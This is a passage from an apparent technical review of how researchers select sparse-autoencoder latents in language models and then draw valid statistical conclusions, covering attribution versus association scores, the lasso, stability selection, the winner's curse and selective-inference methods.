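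For latents selected with FDFI, the median attribution of a one-unit steering edit was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. A typical coefficient therefore overstated the effect by a factor of 20 or more. Noise in the coefficients does not explain this. If the coefficient and the attribution had been equal, noise would have produced median ratios of about 7–23%, and none of 20,000 simulations of that case gave a ratio as low as the observed one. The evidence about signs is weaker. The coefficient and the attribution had opposite signs for 22–36% of latents, but noise alone could produce that many. Among the 141 cases in which both were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

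Coefficients overstated the effect even more for the latents chosen because they had the largest coefficients. Their coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the effect that Guo and colleagues measured when they steered by a small amount. For all 380 of these latents, the attribution was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was.

The probe predicted the sign of an ablation's effect correctly only 17–35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, partly because it read only the last token. When a latent was inactive there, the probe predicted an effect of zero, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong sign. About a third of the selected latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma models had a noticeable attribution but a predicted effect of zero or nearly zero. A probe that averaged over all the prompt's tokens almost removed this problem, but it still overstated the effects several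 times over, and the sign of its prediction disagreed with that of the attribution for 16–54% of latents.

Guo and colleagues fixed three analyses in advance: comparing coefficients with attributions, steering latents with large coefficients in small steps, and ablating single latents. They designed several others after seeing the overall results, including the breakdown of the zero predictions, the averaged probe and the steering at larger sizes. At five times a latent's maximum activation, attribution had large errors for 65–74% of the latents selected with FDFI and 39–60% of those selected for large coefficients. Even there, attribution was closer to the measured response than the probe's coefficient in at least 95% of cases.

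### Supposed reasoning features

A feature may track a broad behaviour such as reasoning because it responds to the kind of text that accompanies the behaviour. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested latents that standard methods would label as reasoning features. They compared each latent's activations on passages of step-by-step reasoning and on ordinary text using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the activations. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 latents with the largest $d$. The average $d$ among these latents was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, so they did separate the two kinds of text.

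Ma and colleagues then identified the tokens that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45–90% of the latents by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a low threshold. Only 23–66% rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Ma and colleagues passed a sample of the remaining latents to another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which had up to ten rounds per latent to try to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half its highest level on reasoning passages. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the meaning but left the latent almost inactive. The researchers judged none of the 248 latents tested to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases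 such as "We are given".

A latent that fired on most reasoning but missed some paraphrases would fail this test, and ten rounds of searching will probably find exceptions to almost any description. The result is good evidence against labelling one of these latents "reasoning", but it does not rule out that some of them contribute to reasoning along with others.

Their small steering experiment is also harder to interpret than they suggest. They added three top latents to Gemma 3 12B at twice their maximum activation and measured its accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but two of these drops are large. The latents clearly affect the output, but steering that strong could disrupt a model even if the latents had nothing to do with reasoning.

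Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why SAEs might favour verbal cues. Suppose the activation on a reasoning passage is the sum of a fixed cue of size $a$, such as the word "wait", and variation of total size $b$ spread over $m$ other directions, which differs from passage to passage. With a sparsity weight $\alpha$, the best sparse code sets to zero any entry smaller than $\alpha/2$. A cue larger than that survives. The variation has a size of only about $b/\sqrt m$ in each direction, so most of it disappears when $m$ is large. The share of its squared size that survives is at most

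$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\alpha\sqrt m}{2b}$$

With $b=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the limit is 48% for 100 directions and 0.3% for 900. The calculation assumes a perfect dictionary and leaves out SAE training, so it shows how the bias could arise but not how strong it is in practice. The problem extends beyond reasoning. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) notes that established methods for selecting latents do not generally separate abstract features from those tied to particular tokens.

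### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

A researcher who wants to steer a model can instead score each latent by how raising its activation changes the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, define two scores to separate this effect from what activates the latent. Both start from the "logit lens", which applies the model's final conversion from activations to logits directly to a latent's decoder direction. The 20 tokens with the highest logits describe the latent. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they steer strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much the probability of the best-ranked token on the list rises, with a small adjustment for its rank. This takes one run of the model per latent.

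Among 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the reverse was true in late layers. A latent in layer 8 that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering it at a suitable strength made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

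Arad and colleagues report that keeping only latents with high output scores improves steering two- to threefold on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text from 0 to 2. Their baseline is the benchmark's original SAE scores, 0.191 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.140 at layer 31. Their own unfiltered run scored 0.293 and 0.387, and the filter raised these to 0.546 and 0.470, gains of 86% and 21%. The filter also discards concepts whose latents score badly, so the filtered average covers an easier set. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

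Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also conclude that a readable latent need not be a useful one, but they favour a different score for choosing latents. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, they trained 90 SAEs on three models and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between how interpretable an SAE's latents were and how well those latents steered the model. The more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65% of the time. They then chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and report steering scores 52.5% higher than with the output score. However, they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which would inflate the gain unless they scored the winning group on fresh prompts.

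*From Input to Output* (2026) instead had a language model judge each latent from descriptions of what activates it and the effect of steering it. On Gemma 2 2B, selecting latents this way scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs, and 23.2% higher than no filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter in this test, so its benefit on the 9B model may not carry over to other models.

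An output score from a single neutral prompt is also representative only if a latent does much the same thing in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this on three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They ablated each latent in every context where it was active and compared the changes in the logits. Few latents changed the logits in the same direction each time. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects in only a handful of directions, while those tied to operations, such as copying an earlier word, had effects in many. This may be because a copying latent promotes whichever word the model is copying. A score that checks a fixed list of tokens would probably miss such latents, even when the model depends on them.

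### Association as a first screen

Association scores can still narrow the search with little compute. They need only the latents' activations, which a researcher can store once and compare with any number of behaviours. Attribution needs a new backward pass for every prompt whenever the behaviour score changes, and it cannot use a score that has no gradient, such as a person's rating of a long answer.

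Simple activation statistics can also find latents that affect behaviour. Hoang and colleagues selected latents active on at least 90% of the prompts that the model answered correctly in a given task. This left between 4 and 78 of about 65,000 latents, depending on the task and the SAE. Ablating each selected set always lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets of the same size with similar activity. In a task that required matching words to labels given in the prompt, ablating nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while random sets left it at 93.6% on average. In the weakest result, accuracy fell to 95.7%, against 98.3% for random sets. Because the latents were ablated together, the results don't show whether each one has an effect.

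A list of latents chosen by association is more reliable than their order in it. In the Turkish example, the latent with the larger effect was on the FDFI list, but in 23rd place. Guo and colleagues tested which scores ranked the latent with the largest steering response first in 28 combinations of model and task. When they steered by one standard deviation, attribution did so in all 28 and FDFI in four, compared with about three expected by chance. Attribution's count fell to 16 when they steered by the maximum activation, and to five when they steered by five times the maximum.

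They also ablated sets of up to ten latents on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's coefficient. Attribution's sets also had larger effects than FDFI's in 23 combinations, but the interval for the average difference ran from $-0.18$ to 1.44, so the data do not settle which method is better. The comparison also favoured attribution, because attribution chose the sets with the largest estimated ablation effect and the comparison measured ablation effect. Guo and colleagues recommend using association scores to find candidates and basing claims about an intervention on evidence from that intervention.

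A screen can still miss important latents, so it helps to keep many more candidates than the final list needs. A latent that is equally active on every prompt does not correlate with any behaviour, however much the output depends on it. Hoang and colleagues' rule would keep such a latent, because it selects latents that are active almost every time.

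## Selecting a small set of features with sparse models

Association scores and attributions rate each latent separately, so several top-ranked latents may be near-copies of each other. A researcher who has to read examples for each latent and test it by intervention would prefer a short list in which each latent adds information the others don't. Sparse models produce such lists by predicting the behaviour from only a few of the available features.

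A short list of features can be worth some loss of accuracy. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compared linear probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probe trained on SAE latents was less accurate than the one trained on raw activations, but it had only a handful of large weights, with the rest close to zero. No weights stood out in the raw-activation probe, so they could not be used to narrow down which activations to examine.

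### Probes with k latents

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses only $k$ latents. There are about $10^{72}$ ways to choose 20 latents out of 32,768, which is too many to try, so researchers usually rank the latents, keep the top $k$ and fit the probe to those. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank latents by the difference between their average activations on positive and negative examples.

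That ranking depends on each latent's scale. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that a latent with large activations can outrank one that separates the two classes better. Dividing each difference by the latent's typical activation would correct this. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such a correction helps when $k$ is below 32 but makes little difference for larger sets.

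The latents also have to be chosen using only the examples the probe is fitted on. In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the training examples into five parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. If the latents were chosen using all five parts, the scores will be too high. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which fits probes with 1, 20 or 100 latents, avoids this by choosing the latents again in each round.

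### The lasso

The lasso is a linear regression that selects features and estimates their coefficients in one step. Let $y$ hold the behaviour scores of the prompts, and let $X$ have a row for each prompt and a column for each of the $p$ latents, with every column scaled to length one. The lasso finds the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|$$

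The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large coefficients. A larger $\lambda$ generally leaves fewer latents in the model.

To see why some coefficients become exactly zero, take a single latent $x$ and let $c=x\cdot y$, which measures how strongly the latent goes with the score. Apart from a constant, the objective is

$$\beta^2-2c\beta+\lambda|\beta|$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, the $\beta^2$ term is negligible. Raising $\beta$ from zero by a small amount $\delta$ therefore changes the objective by $(\lambda-2c)\delta$, and lowering $\beta$ by $\delta$ changes the objective by $(\lambda+2c)\delta$. If $c$ lies between $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$, neither change reduces the objective, so the best coefficient is exactly zero. If $c$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, the best coefficient is $c-\lambda/2$.

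A squared penalty, $\lambda\beta^2$, does not set small coefficients to zero because its slope is zero at $\beta=0$. The resulting coefficient is $c/(1+\lambda)$, which is zero only if $c$ is zero. With $\lambda=4$ and $c=1.5$, the lasso gives a coefficient of 0 and the squared penalty gives 0.3.

With many latents, the same rule applies to each, except that $c$ measures how strongly the latent correlates with the part of the score that the other latents do not explain.

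If the behaviour is a yes-or-no label, the usual choice is L1-penalised logistic regression. With $y_i$ equal to 0 or 1 and $\pi_i$ the predicted probability of a 1, it minimises

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log \pi_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\pi_i)\big]+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|,\qquad \pi_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+x_i\cdot\beta)}}$$

An L1 penalty can set coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. Researchers often rank the features first and then fit an L1-penalised model to the highest-ranked ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim rank the latents, keep 1,024 and fit an L1-penalised probe to those, which can drop many more.

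### Two nearly identical latents

Suppose latents A and B each fire on 100 prompts, always at a strength of 1, and 99 of those prompts are the same. After scaling, each column has entries of 0.1 where the latent fires, and $x_A\cdot x_B=0.99$. The behaviour scores on the 99 shared prompts add up to 49.1. The prompt on which only A fires scores 0.9, and the one on which only B fires scores 0.1. Then

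$$c_A=0.1\times(49.1+0.9)=5.00,\qquad c_B=0.1\times(49.1+0.1)=4.92$$

With $\lambda=4$, the lasso gives A a coefficient of $5-2=3$. B's remaining association with the score is then $4.92-0.99\times3=1.95$, which is below the cut-off of 2, so B gets a coefficient of zero.

If the scores of the two unshared prompts are swapped, the lasso keeps B with a coefficient of 3 and drops A. Two prompts out of 101 determine which latent the researcher reports, even though both models make the same predictions on the other 99. If the scores of those two prompts differed by less than about 0.3, the lasso would keep both latents.

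Faletto and Bien (2022) prove a general version of this in *Cluster Stability Selection*. In their setting, two features are slightly noisy copies of a hidden variable that affects the outcome, and a third, independent feature has a slightly weaker effect. As $\lambda$ falls from a high value, one of the copies usually enters the model first, followed by the third feature. With enough data, each copy enters first about half the time.

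The penalty shrinks the coefficients that survive. In the example, the average score on the prompts where A fires is 0.5, but the model predicts only 0.3 there. Refitting without the penalty would remove the shrinkage, but an ordinary test of the refitted coefficient on the same data would be double dipping.

A lasso coefficient describes how the score varies with a latent when the other surviving latents stay the same, so its size or even its sign can change when another latent enters the model. A latent with a coefficient of zero can still be related to the behaviour, as B shows. A large coefficient does not predict what steering would do, because it is estimated from natural prompts, like the probe coefficients that Guo and colleagues tested.

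### Stability selection

One response to this instability is to repeat the selection on many random subsets of the data. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) runs the lasso on about 100 random halves of the examples and reports the features selected in at least a share $\tau$ of the runs, where $\tau$ is typically between 60% and 90%.

The procedure comes with a bound on the number of false selections, $V$. If the lasso keeps $q$ features on average in each run and $\tau$ is above one half, then

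$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{1}{2\tau-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

For example, if the lasso keeps 100 of 32,768 latents per run and the threshold is 90%, the expected number of false selections is at most $10{,}000/(0.8\times32{,}768)\approx0.38$. At a threshold of 60%, it is at most 1.5. The bound limits the expected number of false selections, whereas the FDR is their expected share of the selected latents.

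The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one population and that the lasso does no worse than random guessing. It also makes a much stronger assumption, that the irrelevant features are interchangeable, so the lasso is as likely to keep any one group of them as any other group of the same size. SAE latents probably violate this, because only some irrelevant latents fire alongside a relevant one.

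*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) drops the last two assumptions by splitting the data into pairs of non-overlapping halves. Its bound instead applies to the expected number of selected features that the lasso rarely keeps. With 1,000 features, 50 kept per run and a 60% threshold, the procedure selects on average at most a quarter as many features with below-average selection probability as a single run on half the data.

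An irrelevant latent that the lasso keeps in most runs does not count as an error under this bound. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) defends the approach on the grounds that such a variable is closely correlated with a relevant one, so it is hard to regard as noise. That is reasonable for prediction, but less so for a researcher looking for what drives a behaviour, who needs to avoid selecting latents that merely accompany the cause.

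Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on vitamin production in 115 samples of bacteria. They left six of 4,088 genes intact and shuffled the others across samples, so that any link between the shuffled genes and vitamin production was due to chance. A lasso with $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones, compared with three in the ordinary lasso. All six did when the researchers also varied the penalty at random from gene to gene. Shuffling broke any correlation between the irrelevant genes and the six intact ones, so the test did not cover irrelevant features that correlate with relevant ones, which is the hardest case for SAE latents.

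Near-copies can also cause the opposite problem, a missed signal. If the lasso keeps A in half of the runs and B in the other half, neither passes a 90% threshold, even though every run kept one of them. Faletto and Bien simulated 100 features, ten of them close copies of the most important variable, and those ten often ranked below features with much weaker effects. They propose counting how often the lasso keeps any member of a group of similar features.

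### Testing SAE latents against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether selecting SAE latents gives better probes than using raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and took activations at the last token of each prompt from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE probes, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

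One study compared a researcher who has only the baselines with one who can also use SAE probes. Each researcher picks the method with the best validation AUC, and the study reports that method's AUC on test data. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Compared directly with logistic regression, they did no better when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, and often did worse when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. One latent identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French.

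SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the tasks when Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's activation on the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when they used each latent's highest activation over all tokens, but fell to 8.7% once they let the baselines combine tokens too.

They used training prompts to rank latents and fit probes, validation data to choose settings and methods, and test prompts to report results. However, they chose which SAEs to study partly by average test AUC across all tasks. This use of test data favoured the SAE probes, so it cannot explain why those probes did worse than the baselines. The choice of layer 20 may have helped the baselines, which performed best there.

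Subhash and Josh, the study's lead authors, had reported in an earlier post that SAE probes won in 27% of combinations of task and training size. They chose the SAE by its test performance, although they chose the best baseline for each task in the same way. In their retrospective, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising SAE results disappeared whenever they worked hard on a baseline.

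Later results mostly agree. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features were known. Probes trained on the activations detected those features with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new type of SAE improved only marginally on older ones on the same 113 tasks.

The selected latents were still useful for inspecting data. When the task was to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing, one latent had an AUC of 0.82 even though it fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. A researcher could have found this flaw in the dataset with logistic regression, but the latent made it easier to see.

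### Generating hypotheses about text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, select latents to suggest which features of a text predict an outcome. They studied clicks on news headlines, star ratings in restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in the US Congress. They trained their SAEs on text embeddings, vectors that summarise a whole text, so the latents describe the texts and not how a model produces a behaviour.

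The lasso selected 20 latents, with $\lambda$ adjusted to leave exactly that many nonzero coefficients. For each one, GPT-4o compared texts that activated it strongly with texts that activated it weakly and wrote three descriptions of the difference, such as "asks a question directly to the reader". The final description was the one that best predicted where the latent fired.

The final test used only held-out texts (about 4,400 pairs of headlines, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speech excerpts), so its p-values are not affected by double dipping. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, marked whether each description applied to each text, and Movva and colleagues regressed the outcome on all 20 sets of marks. They counted a hypothesis as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025, or 5% divided by the 20 tests. Of the 60 hypotheses across the three datasets, 45 were significant, compared with 24, 23 and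 20 for three other methods.

Movva and colleagues also kept duplicate headlines together when they split the data, and did the same with excerpts from the same speech. They did not do this for speakers, so the same politicians almost certainly appear in both the training and held-out speeches. The results support predictions about new speeches from that Congress but are weaker evidence about other politicians. Some statistically significant hypotheses are of little interest. For example, the strongest marker of a Republican speaker was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent".

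Running the lasso directly on the embeddings gave 30 significant hypotheses out of 60, but it predicted the outcomes almost as well as using the SAE, with an average score of 0.706 against 0.717. The SAE's main advantage was that its latents were easier to describe accurately. This fits the argument by Peng, Movva and colleagues in *Position* that SAEs may be more effective for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on concepts a researcher already knows.

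An association confirmed on held-out data may not show that the network uses the feature. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) split a million simulated events from a particle detector into five parts. They used 75% to train an SAE, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find latents that matched physical concepts, 6% to confirm the matches and 2% for interventions. Latents for properties such as an event's brightness passed the held-out tests, but removing them had almost no effect on the network's estimate of the particle's direction.

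## Tests and confidence intervals after a search

### The winner's curse

The feature at the top of a ranked list tends to look better than it is, a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a researcher scores 10,000 features, none of them related to the behaviour, and divides each association score by its standard error to get a z-score. Each z-score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are independent, the largest is about 3.85 on average. An ordinary 95% interval around that value runs from 1.89 to 5.81, which excludes the true value of zero.

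In the no-signal simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, which had only 100 candidates, the ordinary 90% interval almost never contained the true value, zero. The interval contains zero only if the largest of the 100 z-scores is below 1.645, and the chance of that is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. With 10,000 candidates, the chance is effectively zero.

The interval did much better when one of the 100 candidates had a true z-score of 3.5 or 7, because the search then usually selected that candidate. A search of 10,000 features would, more often than not, select a worthless feature over one with a true z-score of 3.5.

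### Right on average, wrong for the wrong winner

The traditional remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval so that all of them are likely to contain their true values at once. With 100 candidates, a 90% interval extends 3.29 standard errors on each side instead of 1.645. The winner's interval is one of the 100, so it also contains its true value at least 90% of the time.

That guarantee is an average over all datasets, including the easy ones. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a search in which one candidate had a true value of 4 and the rest had 0:

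| 90% interval for the winner | Ordinary | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true value, all datasets | 85.2% | 98.3% |
| When the best candidate won | 93.6% | 100% |
| When another candidate won | 0% | 81.1% |

Judging by the figures, the wrong candidate won in about 9% of the datasets. To win, a candidate with a true value of 0 had to beat one that usually scored around 4, so its score was often more than 3.29 standard errors too high. The Bonferroni interval therefore missed the true value most often in the datasets where the wrong candidate won.

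The 98.3% is unconditional coverage. Conditional coverage is a stricter standard that requires the interval to contain the true value 90% of the time among the datasets that led to the same choice. Neufeld and colleagues prefer it because a researcher usually acts on the choice, for example by adopting the policy that did best in a trial. If only unconditional coverage is guaranteed, a researcher who adopts the wrong policy is also likely to be misled about how well it works. The same applies to someone who plans to steer a model with the one latent a search found.

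The average guarantee has practical advantages over conditional coverage, which can remove nearly all of a test's power, as Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge. A Bonferroni interval is also valid however the researcher chose the feature, even by eye, whereas most conditional methods require an exact description of the choice. With 10,000 features, 95% Bonferroni intervals are 2.3 times as wide as unadjusted ones.

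### Conditioning on the selection event

Conditional methods control the selective error rate, the probability of a false positive among the hypotheses that researchers test. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) gives a simple example in which researchers test an effect only if its z-score is above 1 or below $-1$. If there is no effect, the usual cut-off of 1.96 gives a false positive in 16% of the tests they run, because 5% of all z-scores pass the cut-off but only 32% are tested. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 lowers the rate to 5%.

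The same reasoning works for the winner of a search:

1. The researcher writes down the selection event, here that feature $k$ had the largest z-score.
2. Given that event, the winner's score no longer follows a normal distribution. It follows a truncated normal distribution, which is the part of the normal curve above the runner-up's score.
3. The runner-up's score is itself random, and its distribution depends on the unknown true values of the other features. The researcher removes this difficulty by also conditioning on the value it actually took, $l$. Conditioning on more than the selection event keeps the test valid but can reduce its power.
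4. For a winner with score $y$ and a supposed true value $\mu$, the selective p-value is the chance of a score above $y$ among scores above $l$:

$$p(\mu)=\frac{1-\Phi(y-\mu)}{1-\Phi(l-\mu)}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Setting $\mu=0$ tests whether the feature has any effect, and the 90% interval contains every $\mu$ for which $p(\mu)$ lies between 0.05 and 0.95. The next table applies the formula to three winners, each with a runner-up that scored 4.0. All p-values are one-sided.

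| Winner's z-score | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value | Ordinary 90% interval | Conditional 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 0.00002 | 0.65 | 2.5 to 5.7 | −25.9 to 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.000003 | 0.11 | 2.9 to 6.1 | −1.6 to 5.9 |
| 6.0 | 0.000000001 | 0.00003 | 4.4 to 7.6 | 4.1 to 7.6 |

Conditioning on the selection removes almost no information when the winner leads clearly, but almost all of it when the lead is narrow. This is why the lower limit is as low as $-25.9$. A feature with a very low true value would hardly ever score above 4, but if it did, its score would be just above 4, as this winner's was.

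The method also discards the evidence that the winner's score reached the runner-up's, since that was part of the selection. If two unrelated features both matter and score 4.5 and 4.0, the winner gets a p-value of 0.11. Near-copies are less of a problem if the researcher accounts for their correlation. If two features' scores are 4.5 and 4.4 and have a correlation of 0.99, holding fixed the part of the runner-up's score that is uncorrelated with the winner's moves the truncation point from 4.4 to $-5.5$. The selective p-value is then the same as the ordinary one, provided no other feature came close.

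### Selective inference for the lasso

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, extended this reasoning to features that the lasso selects. They treated the features' values as fixed and assumed that the outcomes $y$ are normally distributed around unknown means with a known variance.

Their key result is that the selection event is a set of linear inequalities in $y$. Take the two nearly identical latents A and B from the lasso example, where $c_A=5.00$ and $c_B=4.92$ measured how strongly each went with the behaviour score. The lasso keeps A with a positive coefficient and drops B exactly when

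$$c_A>\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|\,c_B-0.99\,(c_A-\tfrac{\lambda}{2})\,\big|<\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

Both $c_A$ and $c_B$ are weighted sums of the scores, so these conditions are linear. For any number of latents, they take the form $Gy\le b$.

Let $t$ be the coefficient under test after refitting the selected model without the penalty, and $s$ its standard error. Lee and colleagues split $y$ into $t$ and a remainder that is independent of $t$, and hold the remainder at its observed value. Each inequality then becomes an upper or lower limit on $t$, or does not involve $t$ at all. If $V^-$ is the tightest lower limit and $V^+$ the tightest upper limit, the one-sided selective p-value is

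$$p=\frac{\Phi(V^+/s)-\Phi(t/s)}{\Phi(V^+/s)-\Phi(V^-/s)}$$

Suppose the noise in each behaviour score has a standard deviation of 1. Then $t=c_A=5$ and $s=1$, and the ordinary p-value is 0.0000003. With $\lambda=4$, the limits are 2 and infinity, and the selective p-value is 0.00001. With $\lambda=9.8$, the lower limit is 4.9, so A only just enters the model, and the selective p-value is 0.60.

B's near miss does not affect either p-value, because once the remainder is fixed, the second condition no longer involves $c_A$. A small selective p-value is therefore evidence that A is associated with the behaviour score, but not that A is a better choice than B. The test also applies only to A's coefficient in the selected model.

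A single set of inequalities describes a selected model together with the signs of its coefficients. Conditioning on the model alone gives shorter intervals but requires combining the limits for every possible pattern of signs, and a model with 20 latents has about a million patterns. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, also conditioning on the signs barely changed the intervals when effects were strong but made them much wider when effects were weak.

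Lee and colleagues also tried the method on a diabetes dataset in which the lasso selected four variables. For the strong effects, the adjusted intervals were almost identical to the ordinary ones, while intervals computed from half of the data were about 1.4 times as wide. One variable looked significant in the ordinary analysis but not after the correction. Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues (2014) applied the same method to procedures that add variables one at a time in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures*, and released an R package called selectiveInference.

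The main weakness of these intervals is that they can be very long when a variable barely enters the model. *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2018) proves that intervals conditional on the model and signs always have infinite expected length. Intervals conditional on the model alone usually do too, unless the lasso keeps almost all or almost none of the variables. A typical interval can still be short, but the length that 0.1% of intervals exceed is roughly ten times the length that 1% exceed.

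The normality assumption matters more after a search. An average over many prompts is close to normal near its centre, but a search selects values far out in the tail, where the approximation is worst. Tian and Taylor (2015), in *Selective inference with a randomized response*, prove that the truncated-normal p-value can stay wrong however large the sample. In their example, each observation is either $-1.5$ or $0.5$ with equal probability, and the researcher reports the average only if its z-score, measured from zero, is above 2.

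### Splitting, carving, thinning and randomised selection

The extreme intervals occur because the search can use up nearly all the information about the feature it selects. Several methods prevent this by limiting how much information the search uses. The table compares them for the simplest case, the average of many normal observations, when the search uses half of the information. Lengths are relative to an ordinary interval computed from all the data.

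| Method | Search uses | Test uses | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conditional inference | all the data | all the data, given the selection | about 1 for a clear choice, no upper limit |
| Sample splitting | half of the examples | the other half | 1.41 |
| Data carving | half of the examples | all the data, given the selection | less than 1.41 |
| Data thinning | a noisy copy of each value | what remains of each value | 1.41 |
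| Randomised selection | the data plus noise of equal variance | the original data, given the selection | less than 1.41 |

**Sample splitting** is the ordinary use of held-out data, with the search run on one part and the test on the other. It assumes only that the two parts are independent, which makes an ordinary test on the second part valid. The search can include steps that can't be written as inequalities, such as reading a latent's top examples and discarding those that make no sense. However, both stages have less data. If 90% of the examples go to the search, the intervals are 3.2 times as long as those computed from all the data.

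Splitting can also leave nothing to test. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, a decision tree sometimes picked out a group with no held-out members, so the group's interval was infinite. Rare latents create the same risk, since a latent that fires on five prompts has a 3% chance of firing on none in a random held-out half. *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (2021) describes another common criticism, that two people who split the same data differently may select different models and so answer different questions. Trying several splits and reporting the best one would be another search, so the researcher should fix the split in advance.

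**Data carving** selects on part of the examples, as splitting does, but then tests on all of them, conditional on the selection. This recovers information in the first part that the search did not use. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2020), in *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals*, proved that if a share $\delta$ of the examples goes to the search, a carved interval is always shorter than $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ times the ordinary length. That limit is the length of the matching split-sample interval.

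The theorem covers a single split of normal data. *Multicarving* repeats the procedure over many random splits and combines the results. *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference* (2020) reports that at a 50% split, multicarving's intervals were no shorter than those from repeated sample splitting. Carving also requires a formula for the conditional distribution or a way to simulate it, and little ready-made software exists for it.

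**Data thinning** splits each value instead of splitting the examples. For a normal value $Y$ with mean $\mu$ and known variance $\sigma^2$, the researcher picks a share $\epsilon$ for the search and draws a random number $\zeta$:

$$\zeta\sim N\big(0,\ \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2\big),\qquad Y^{\text{sel}}=\epsilon Y+\zeta,\qquad Y^{\text{inf}}=Y-Y^{\text{sel}}$$

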